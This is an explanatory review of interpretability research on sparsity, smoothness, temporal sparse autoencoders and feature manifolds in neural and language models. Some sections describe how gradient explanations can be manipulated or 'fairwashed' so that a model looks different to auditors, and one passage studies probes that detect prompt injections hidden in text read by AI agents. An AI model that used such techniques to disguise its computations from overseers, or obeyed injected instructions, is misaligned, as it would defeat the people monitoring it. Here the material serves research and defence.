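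A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tests whether people can explain single weights. In weight-sparse models trained on code and on simple stories, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had explanations that passed the paper's two checks. This was not true of Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model.

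## What does smoothness add to interpretability?

Sparsity reduces the number of features or connections a person has to consider at once. Smoothness limits how much changes between similar inputs, so what someone learns about one should roughly hold for the others. Researchers have smoothed latent spaces, a network's response to its input, the features of a text, and the curves they show readers. The benefits differ, and smoothing can also remove important details.

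### Speech in a smoother latent space

*Smooth InfoMax* (Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas, 2024) trains networks to represent speech in a latent space with few gaps or sudden changes. It builds on Greedy InfoMax, which divides a network into modules and trains each one separately, without labels. Each module turns short patches of a recording into vectors and learns to distinguish the patches that come next from random ones.

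In Smooth InfoMax, a module outputs a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate, then draws the coordinate's value at random from that bell curve. Training adds a penalty,

β · ½ · Σᵢ ( μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ² ),

where β sets its strength. The penalty is zero only if every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, which is a standard normal distribution. A module that always produced this distribution would carry no information about the speech, so training has to compromise. The random noise turns each patch from a point into a small cloud, and the penalty crowds the clouds together around the origin. Neighbouring points should then represent similar sounds, though Denoodt and colleagues offer this as a conjecture.

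To check this, they trained a decoder on artificial recordings of simple syllables. They encoded "bidi" and "baga", mixed the two representations in varying proportions, and decoded the mixtures. The sound wave changed gradually from one word to the other, without producing nonsense in between. But they give no matching result for Greedy InfoMax, and any continuous decoder will produce some gradual change, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed.

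A better comparison measures how many coordinates matter. Denoodt and colleagues compared the 512-coordinate representations of two recordings and replaced the 64 coordinates that differed most in the first with their values from the second. They decoded the result and measured how far it remained from the second recording, where 100% means the replacement had no effect and 0% means a perfect match.

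| Module | Artificial speech, Greedy → Smooth | LibriSpeech recordings, Greedy → Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% → 18% | 58% → 11% |
| Second | 78% → 21% | 67% → 32% |
| Third | 81% → 28% | 66% → 52% |

Linear classifiers that identified vowels or speakers also had more weights near zero with Smooth InfoMax, which suggests that fewer coordinates hold information about vowels and speakers. The weights are weaker evidence than the table because they depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubled, a classifier could halve its weights and make the same predictions.

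Both results are more about dimension than smoothness. A similar penalty switched off about four of the ten coordinates in the digit model that Ross and colleagues tested. A switched-off coordinate produces only standard normal noise, so the neat bell curves that Denoodt and colleagues found in individual coordinates don't show that those coordinates carry information.

The standard normal distribution is also the round cloud from the slant and thickness example, which looks the same after any rotation. Matching it therefore can't make a model more likely to learn coordinates that people could name. If training does have that effect, the cause must be something else, such as the separate noise on each coordinate. Denoodt and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that the penalty disentangles factors, and they did not ask people to name or use the coordinates.

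The penalty reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the final representations from 95.2% to 92.6% for vowels, from 50.0% to 44.5% for syllables, and from 98.6% to 96.0% for speakers. In the first module, accuracy for speakers fell from 88% to 68%.

### Clearer gradient images

Smoothness from input to output matters for the input gradient, one of the most common ways to explain an image classifier. The gradient gives, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Researchers display it as an image that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. For ordinary networks, this image often looks like noise.

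Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried to make the gradients clearer by penalising large ones during training. If H(x) is the network's prediction error on image x, training minimises

H(x) + λ · ‖∇H(x)‖²,

where ∇H(x) is the gradient and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun proposed this method in 1992. The length of the gradient is the greatest rate at which the error changes near x, so the penalty lowers a local version of the Lipschitz constant, though only at the training images.

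Adversarial training has a similar aim. An attacker can use the gradient to change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. The network may then misclassify an image that looks the same to a person. In adversarial training, the developer generates such images throughout training and includes them with their correct labels.

Ross and Doshi-Velez compared gradient images on three datasets of digits and letters. The images from networks trained with a gradient penalty looked smoother and made more intuitive sense to them. Adversarial training helped only slightly. They write that they cannot make quantitative claims about this difference.

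In their pilot study, 11 people saw digits that an attack had altered until a network mistook them for a different digit. The participants gave the two labels they found most plausible, but didn't judge any gradient images. If a network responds to the same properties as people do, an image that fools the network should be more likely to fool people too.

| Network | First choice matched the network's mistake: handwritten digits | House numbers | Mistake was reasonable: handwritten digits | House numbers |
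|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% | 26.0% | 63.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% | 41.8% | 81.5% |

The differences in how often mistakes were reasonable had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. A mistake also counted as reasonable if the participant could not recognise any digit, so an attack that ruined the image raised the network's rate of reasonable mistakes. The study did not include adversarially trained networks. It is weak evidence that a gradient penalty makes a network's mistakes more understandable, and it does not test whether clearer gradient images help people understand the network.

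### One prediction, two explanations

A gradient can change a great deal between two inputs even when the output does not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, exploited this to give an image almost any explanation they liked. They searched for a slightly altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − target‖² + γ · ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its explanation matched that of a cat photograph, although the change was hardly visible and the classification stayed the same. They succeeded with six explanation methods, testing each on 100 images.

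The cause is the curvature of the surface formed by all the inputs that give a particular output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it can change direction a lot over a short distance along the surface only if the surface bends sharply. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface.

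A function with two inputs shows why limiting the Lipschitz constant isn't enough:

g(x, y) = x + 0.01 · sin(100y).

At x = 0 and y = 0, the gradient is (1, 1), so the two inputs seem equally important and raising y raises the output. If y increases to about 0.031, the output is again 0, but the gradient is (1, −1), so raising y now lowers the output. This reversal happens even though the gradient's length never exceeds 1.42. A gradient penalty limits the slope, but a stable explanation requires a limit on how quickly the slope changes.

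In a network with ReLU, the slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a rounded version,

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx)),

where a smaller β gives a gentler bend. Their limit on how much an explanation can change is proportional to β. They left the original network in place to make predictions and used the rounded copy only to compute explanations. This recovered the original explanations of manipulated images. An existing method called SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, worked about equally well but typically took 10 to 50 times as much computation.

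Ross and Doshi-Velez had already objected that smoothing only the explanation can hide a real sensitivity. In the example above, averaging the gradient over a range of y gives about (1, 0), as if y had no effect. This is a fair summary for large changes in y, which never move the output by more than 0.02. But for tiny changes, like those used in adversarial attacks, y matters as much as x. Training a smoother network avoids this problem because the predictions and the explanation then come from the same function.

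### What does a gradient image describe?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more fundamental objection. A classifier usually computes a score fᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 7 and 6. The added number can depend on the image. If it is 100 times the brightness of the top-left pixel, the gradient of any score will make that pixel look extremely important, even though the addition does not affect the predictions. Smoothness does not prevent this, because the added function is itself smooth.

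This trick doesn't affect gradients that depend only on the probabilities, such as the ones Ross and Doshi-Velez displayed. For the prediction error, Srinivas and Fleuret describe a different trick, which adds a fine ripple ε · sin(mx). The ripple changes the error by at most ε but can change the gradient by up to m · ε for each pixel, which is 10 when ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000. Smoothness does help here, because a gradient penalty would discourage the ripple.

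The gradients of a classifier's scores often look meaningful, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also roughly model what images in each class look like. The gradient would then show what would make an image more typical of its class, which may differ from what the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

They tested this by training a ResNet on the CIFAR-100 image dataset in four ways. One version had a penalty meant to improve the implicit model of the images, and another had a penalty meant to make it worse. They then generated images by repeatedly adjusting random inputs to raise a class's score, and checked how often a separate network recognised the intended class.

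| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Better implicit model | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Worse implicit model | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The gradient penalty and the better implicit model also gave the clearest gradient images. Networks trained with them stayed more accurate when Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels with the lowest gradients, which suggests that their gradients were better at identifying unimportant pixels. Smoother networks might simply cope better with damaged images, so the researchers also tested the ordinary network on images with pixels replaced according to each of the four networks' gradients. The gradients of the two smoother networks were better than the ordinary network's own at identifying pixels it didn't need.

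This is good evidence that clearer gradients contain useful information. But if another network's gradients explain a network better than its own gradients do, much of that information is probably about the photographs. A clear gradient image could therefore be a poor guide to anything unusual about the network being explained. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding score gradients or, failing that, using networks trained in one of the two smoother ways. Several other studies had also found clearer gradient images in adversarially trained networks, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training the implicit model may have similar effects to adversarial training.

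*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) extends the objection to gradients of any output (fairwashing means making a model look fairer than it is). If the data lie on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it, a network's outputs on the data determine its gradient only along the manifold, and the perpendicular part can take any value. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every image, someone could alter the network to make that pixel seem important or unimportant without changing its output on any of those images.

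Low intrinsic dimension therefore makes gradients less reliable. If images of 784 pixels varied in only 15 ways, the data would not constrain the gradient in the other 769 directions at each point. Researchers could look only at the part of the gradient along the manifold, but they would first have to estimate the directions in which real images vary.

### Features that persist along a text

An ordinary sparse autoencoder processes each token separately, and many of its features respond to particular words or punctuation marks. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) wanted features that describe what a passage is about. A topic usually lasts for many words, while grammar changes from word to word. So they set aside 20% of about 16,000 features as "high-level" and encouraged the activations of these features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens.

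For each text in a training batch, they minimised

−log [ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾) ],

where zₜ holds the high-level features at token t, s measures the similarity of two vectors, and j runs over all the texts in the batch. (They also added the same term with the roles of the two tokens swapped.) The top of the fraction favours similarity within a text. The bottom discourages similarity between texts, without which the features could satisfy the first demand by never changing.

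In two language models, probes using these features identified a token's subject area and source exam question more accurately than probes using ordinary sparse features. Probes for parts of speech lost little or no accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated texts, such as Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita. The most active features changed clearly at the joins and fluctuated less in between. Some stayed active after their own text had ended. The autoencoder receives only the current token's activations, so this leftover signal must come from the language model, as Bhalla and colleagues suggest.

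Individual temporal features were no easier to describe than ordinary ones. A language model wrote the descriptions, and a separate run of the same model tested them. For Gemma 2, the average score was 0.83 for both kinds of feature. No people rated the features. The main advantage of smoothness is that it makes a whole passage easier to follow, because readers have fewer changes to track.

Following whole passages did lead to one useful discovery, when Bhalla and colleagues found a length difference in a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers. Some features that were more active in rejected answers, such as "legal and formal language", seemed unrelated to harm but tracked length. Rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and preferred ones 38, so a model trained on these preferences might learn to favour short answers.

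In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained temporal sparse autoencoders again and confirmed the difference in smoothness for only one of the two models. The table shows how sharply features change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activations, so lower values mean smoother features.

| Language model | Original result: high-level / other features | Retest: high-level / other features |
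|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.18 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.10 / 0.15 |

In the retest on Pythia, the features meant to be smooth changed more sharply than the others, so the method may be sensitive to training details.

### What slow features miss

Features that persist are poorly suited to marking the moment something happens. Bhalla and colleagues saw a related trade-off when they compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it. Probe accuracy rose by 0.11 for identifying which question a token came from, but fell by 0.10 for parts of speech.

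Luo and colleagues let training determine how long each feature persists. At each token, a feature's state h is a mixture of its previous state and its new activation a:

hₜ = λ · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · aₜ.

Each feature has its own λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, the state halves one token after the activation stops, while at 0.99 halving takes 69 tokens. But at 0.99 the state also takes 69 tokens to reach half its full strength after a new, constant activation starts, so a longer memory always brings a longer delay.

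The researchers tested this trade-off on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email. They ran transcripts of agents at work through a separate language model and trained probes on its features. Probes on the fastest half of the features and on ordinary sparse features detected injections best at the end of the suspicious text. Their accuracy then fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while the slowest 1% of features retained a clearer signal.

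Pushing the activations along directions built from slow features also had the largest effect on whether this monitoring model reported an injection. The experiment doesn't show that these features influenced the original agents. The slow features were harder to describe, scoring 0.79 on Gemma 2 compared with 0.89 for the fast ones. This may be partly because the test uses short passages, which suit features that respond to single words.

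*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) used texts with abrupt changes of scene. Temporal sparse features followed a smoother path than ordinary ones but marked the changes only weakly, with a score of 0.10. Ordinary sparse features scored 0.02, so the weak result wasn't clearly caused by smoothness. A summary of 128 numbers, trained so that each state predicts the next, scored 0.66. This showed that a representation can be stable within a scene and still change clearly between scenes.

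*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that gradually turn noise into pictures. Two designs that used the same features at every step located a sudden switch with 0.35 and 0.31 accuracy, where chance is 0.25. A design with separate features for each step reached 0.63, but its features could not be followed from one step to the next.

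A possible solution is to store lasting and new information separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the previous 500 tokens' activations could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. They split the activations into a part predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder containing new information. The predictable part changed slowly enough to divide stories into events, while surprising words could still appear in the remainder. By contrast, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains SAEs on activations averaged over a whole span of text. This suits questions about the span as a whole but can't show when something happened within it.

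### Smooth curves and real jumps

Smoothness can also mislead when it makes a graph easier to read. A generalised additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions of each input,

prediction = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

so a reader can plot each function as a curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) attributes the interpretability of these models to this restriction. The functions can be smooth curves, or they can be sums of small decision trees, which produce steps.

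Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared several methods for fitting generalized additive models (GAMs) in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*. Equally accurate models could have different or even contradictory curves, so a reader can't decide which curve to trust from accuracy alone. They judged tree-based models the most trustworthy overall, based on a balance of accuracy, fidelity to the data and the number of inputs used. The comparison therefore didn't directly test step-shaped curves against smooth ones.

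A smooth curve can hide a sudden drop, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the risk of a complication is 0% at age 40 and rises by 0.2 percentage points a year. From age 65, doctors give every patient a drug that lowers the risk by 4 points. The risk reaches 5% just before 65, drops to 1%, then rises again. With equal numbers of patients at every age, a curve that averages the risk over a ten-year age window falls steadily from 4% at age 60 to 2% at age 70. A reader would conclude that people become safer as they go through their sixties, even though ageing raises their risk throughout and only the drug lowers it.

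Trees have the opposite weakness, because a few unusual patients can cause a tree to add a step that isn't real. A researcher can check whether a step is real by refitting the model on other patients and looking for a cause, such as a treatment that starts at the age where the step occurs.

It also matters whether the model itself is smooth or only its graph. A smooth model's graph shows accurately what the model will predict, even where the prediction is wrong. If someone smooths only the graph of a model with steps, the reader also loses that accurate view of the predictions. The model's prediction would still fall by 4 points on a patient's 65th birthday, but the doctor would not see the sudden drop in the graph.

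## Does a simple curve in the activations mean a simple computation?

A smooth curve in a model's activations can mislead because it shows how the model stores a quantity, but not how the model calculates or uses it. Language models store many continuous quantities, such as dates, colours and places on a map, along feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space. In a few cases, researchers have also traced the computation around such a curve, so we can compare the two.

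### How a language model knows when a line is full

The most detailed case comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026; first published in October 2025), which studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. Old emails, court rulings and program code often have a maximum line width. A person can see the right-hand edge, but the model receives only tokens, which carry no information about their length. It has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

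In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the right next word is "tin", the model writes it, since the word and the space before it bring the line to 46. If the right word is "aluminum", the model starts a new line, since the current one would reach 51.

Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's early activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages follow a twisting curve that resembles a helix. The count alone determines a point's position on the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1, while its linear dimension is 6.

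A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which means that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance. It would be natural to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line, but a probe can do this well on a curve. Take an invented helix that places the count c at

(cos 10c°, sin 10c°, 0.01c).

A probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers the count c perfectly. But the count 0 is much closer to 36 (a distance of 0.36) than to 18 (2.01), which would be impossible if the counts lay in order along a straight line.

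### Why the model bends the count

If a model represented 150 counts along a line from the origin, some vectors would have to be far longer than others, or neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. A curve through several dimensions keeps the vectors similar in length and the counts distinct.

A curve also makes comparison easier. An attention head multiplies the vector at the current position by one matrix and the vectors at earlier positions by another, and attends most to the earlier position where the dot product of the results is largest. Suppose that the model stored the count i and the line width k as plain numbers. Their product is 2,250 when i is 45 and k is 50, and 4,500 when i is 45 and k is 100, although the first line is almost full and the second has 55 characters left. If the model instead places both on a circle at 2° per character, the dot product is

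cos( 2° · (k − i) ),

which is largest when the count equals the width. Rotating the counts forward by 10° moves this peak to five characters before the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, which they call boundary heads, that work much like this. Before a head applies its matrices, the vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the vector for each count lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

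One boundary head isn't enough to measure the distance to the end of the line, because its response rises and then falls as the end approaches. One head, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. At least two other heads peak at different distances, and the sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter. In the model's late layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91.

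Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Deleting the directions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break but hardly affected them otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only the six-dimensional part.

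### The machinery behind the curve

How the model produces the count is harder to describe. Gurnee and colleagues call this the most complicated mechanism they studied. The first layer's estimate comes mainly from five attention heads. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the model adds the outputs. Six more heads in the second layer refine the estimate, raising its R² from 0.93 to 0.97.

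As a rough rule, each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Suppose a head switches after 8 tokens and can spread its attention over another 8. Since a token averages about four characters, the head's output represents about 32 characters while it attends to the line break, and about 64 once the line break is out of its range. The head then adjusts this estimate if the recent tokens are longer or shorter than average. Combining heads that switch at different points gives a finer estimate.

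The curve is therefore much simpler than the computation that produces it. The model combines about a dozen crude estimates, but someone who saw only the curve might guess that the model adds up exact token lengths.

Knowing about the heads also led the researchers to a discovery they could not have made from the curve alone. Some of the heads attend to the string "@@" in records of changes to program code, where it marks a place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it, and the model stopped predicting a line break. Most of 180 other two-character strings had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. A few, mostly related to code, also disrupted that prediction. The new mistake is strong evidence for the account of the heads, as with the bracket circuit that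 Gao and colleagues described.

### A shorter description at a high price

Gurnee and colleagues first found the character count through sparse features. Ten features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. These features describe the same curve in pieces. If the line width also had ten features, a reader might have to check 100 pairs to understand a boundary head. Describing the head as rotating one curve to line up with the other covers all 100. Gurnee and colleagues call the added complexity of the longer description a "complexity tax". In this case, low-dimensional geometry made a computation easier to understand.

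Finding the geometry took a lot of work. The researchers first tried probes and interventions without sparse features, and made little progress. They didn't know that the model stores the line width separately from the count, and only at line breaks, so they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. A dictionary of 10 million sparse features gave them a starting point, but they found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks. They could tell these features apart only after testing them on specially made text.

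The variable also helped, because character count can be calculated for any text and the researchers could change it at will. They write that the approach takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult for concepts that have no obvious scale. Even for character count, they did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

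Newer methods take less work, but they still need a known variable. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) finds the curve for a labelled quantity by learning which functions of that quantity a linear probe can predict. Using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, the method found a curve in Llama 2, and moving the activations along it changed the release years the model gave. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compare shapes that the researcher proposes, such as a line, a circle or a set of clusters. They warn that rival shapes often get similar scores, so they add statistical tests to choose between them.

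The shape of the curve matters when someone wants to change what a model does. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama 3.2 model lists of random numbers from normal distributions with different means and a standard deviation of 100. Linear probes could identify the mean with up to 99% accuracy, but the activations for different means lay on a curve. When the researchers moved activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700, the model's predictions near 500 became much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to 100. The straight path leaves the curve, just as the midpoint between two points on a circle lies inside the circle.

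### Two ways to add on a clock

Different algorithms can also use the same curve. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when there are 12 hours. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around at 59. The networks usually learned to place the numbers on circles.

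One way to use a circle is to add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, the same direction as 30°, which is the position of 1. A network that stores cosines and sines can do this with the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and a similar one for the sine. Both require multiplying parts of one number's vector by parts of the other's. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm, which earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had described.

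The pizza algorithm averages the two vectors instead, which gives the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

cos((α − β)/2) · ( cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2) ).

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, though possibly on opposite sides of the centre. The network therefore has to determine which line the midpoint is on, like finding a pair of opposite pizza slices. This requires something like an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLU units, but doesn't require multiplying the two inputs.

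| Sum on a 12-hour clock | Angles of the two numbers | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 180° and 210° | 195° | 0.97 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 30° and 210° | None | 0 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 60° and 240° | None | 0 |

The first two midpoints lie on one line, and doubling either angle gives the direction of 1. The algorithm fails on the last two pairs because the midpoint of two opposite numbers is always the centre, whether their sum is 8 or 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

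The circles of numbers alone could not show which algorithm either network used, so Zhong and colleagues inferred it from the networks' outputs. Under the pizza algorithm, a network should be less confident when the midpoint is near the centre, so its score for the right answer should depend on the gap between the two numbers. Under the clock algorithm, the gap should not matter. In a network whose attention was fixed, the scores did depend on the gap. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in this network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The scores did not depend on the gap in a network with ordinary attention, which can multiply its inputs.

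### Are the two algorithms really different?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one of each kind, looking at the inputs to the neurons after the attention step. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and applied PCA to each group. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than forming the ring expected from the clock algorithm.

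A theorem explains the disc. If α and β are the angles of the two numbers, earlier work had found that the input to each neuron is close to

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

where φ and ψ are constants for that neuron. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activations have two linear dimensions and form a disc. If they are unrelated, the activations have four linear dimensions and form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for each number. Neurons of this form can't produce the clock's ring. In hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were usually about equal with both kinds of attention. Networks that received the two numbers' vectors side by side, without adding them, formed a torus.

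This seriously challenges the claim that ordinary attention produces a clock, but it doesn't fully establish that the two networks perform the same computation. The theorem assumes a form for the neurons that holds only approximately, and similar geometry at one layer does not by itself explain why the networks' outputs depended so differently on the gap between the numbers.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also put the disc and the torus in one class, because the torus can be flattened into the disc. But flattening loses information, since 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are separate points on the torus and become the same point on the disc. They found that networks with a torus could go straight to a ring of answers in the next layer, whereas networks with a disc often needed more steps.

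*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a still more general description. It argues that pizza and clock networks both use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Each group of neurons favours evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and the groups together single out one answer. The paper accepts that the networks differ at a lower level, so whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. Someone who wants to predict which sums a network gets wrong needs the detail about nearly opposite numbers.

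### Helices and rules of thumb

Gurnee and colleagues describe earlier studies that found large language models also arrange ordinary numbers along a helix. It resembles the helix of neutron numbers that Kitouni and colleagues found. A number's position along the axis would give its size, and its position around the axis could give its last digit. This arrangement could support addition by a method like the clock.

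*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites two other studies that describe a much less elegant computation. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each applying only to certain ranges of numbers. An analysis of a Claude model adding 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on a rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92.

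The two accounts may be compatible, since the helix describes how a model stores numbers and the rules describe how it combines them. For example, if one part of a model estimates that the sum is around 92 and another computes that it ends in 5, the model can output 95. Both parts could read their inputs from the same helix. But finding the helix would not tell researchers how many such rules there are or where they fail.

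Kumar and colleagues describe a similar example, a model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and encoded the state of the board in its activations. Later work found that the model updated this encoding with many narrow rules instead of the general rule for capturing pieces. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

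### Similar probes, different geometry

The line-breaking study covers one model and one task. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) looked for the same kind of geometry in three smaller models and four tasks. The models had to keep track of how deeply brackets were nested, how far a line of Python code was indented, which row and column of a table the text had reached, and how many digits a number had.

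Bassi and Tomar tested whether attention heads rearrange a curve. They measured the distances between the average activations for each value, such as each level of indentation, before and after applying the matrix that a head uses at the current position. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of distances, so it is 0 if the head preserves the shape.

| Task and measure | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion |
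|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation: probe accuracy | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Indentation: highest twist | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Bracket depth: probe accuracy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Bracket depth: highest twist | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Size of number: probe R² | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Size of number: highest twist | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Probes decoded indentation about equally well in all three models, but heads in Qwen3 rearranged the geometry of indentation much more than heads in the Gemma models did. Qwen3 has more heads, which makes a high maximum twist more likely, but its average twist was also higher. The probe results alone would have suggested that the three models handle indentation the same way.

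A high twist score isn't enough to show an orderly computation either. In Qwen3, the heads that twisted indentation most kept the levels in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but those that twisted number size most scrambled the order, with a correlation of at most 0.23. The score also measures only what a head's matrix would do to the averages. Bassi and Tomar tested whether the directions they found matter to a probe, but not whether those directions affect what the model writes.

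Bracket depth shows that a low linear dimension can make a representation look better than it is. In all three models, one component held more than 90% of the variance between depths, and only table columns gave a similarly compact result. Yet probes identified the depth of new examples correctly only 53% to 57% of the time (guessing would give 9%). In the smallest model, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. One outlying value can put most of the variance on one component, even if the other values are poorly ordered along it. Much of this "curve" may therefore be the difference between being inside a bracket and outside one.

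### Curves that come from word counts

A model can learn a simple curve without doing any calculation with it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves this for word vectors learned from how often pairs of words occur near each other. These vectors form a fixed table with one entry per word, so the model looks up a word's vector without computing anything.

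The proof starts from a symmetry. If the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, then March is related to April as August is to September. A simplified version with four seasons shows why this produces a circle. Suppose that the strength of association is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
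|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Winter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The word vectors follow the main eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. One is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is the same for every season and disappears when we subtract the average. The next two are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which the table multiplies by 2. If we use these two as coordinates, spring is at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). The seasons therefore lie on a circle in the right order, although the program never learned that a year repeats.

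With more points, the eigenvectors are cosines and sines of increasing frequency. If the association fades exponentially with distance, the higher-frequency waves have smaller amplitudes, so the first two components form a circle and later ones add ripples. For sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, a similar proof shows that the curve is open and rippled. Karkada and colleagues also proved that a linear probe can recover a position, such as a year, more accurately as it uses more of these components. Word statistics alone can therefore produce both the curve and a successful probe.

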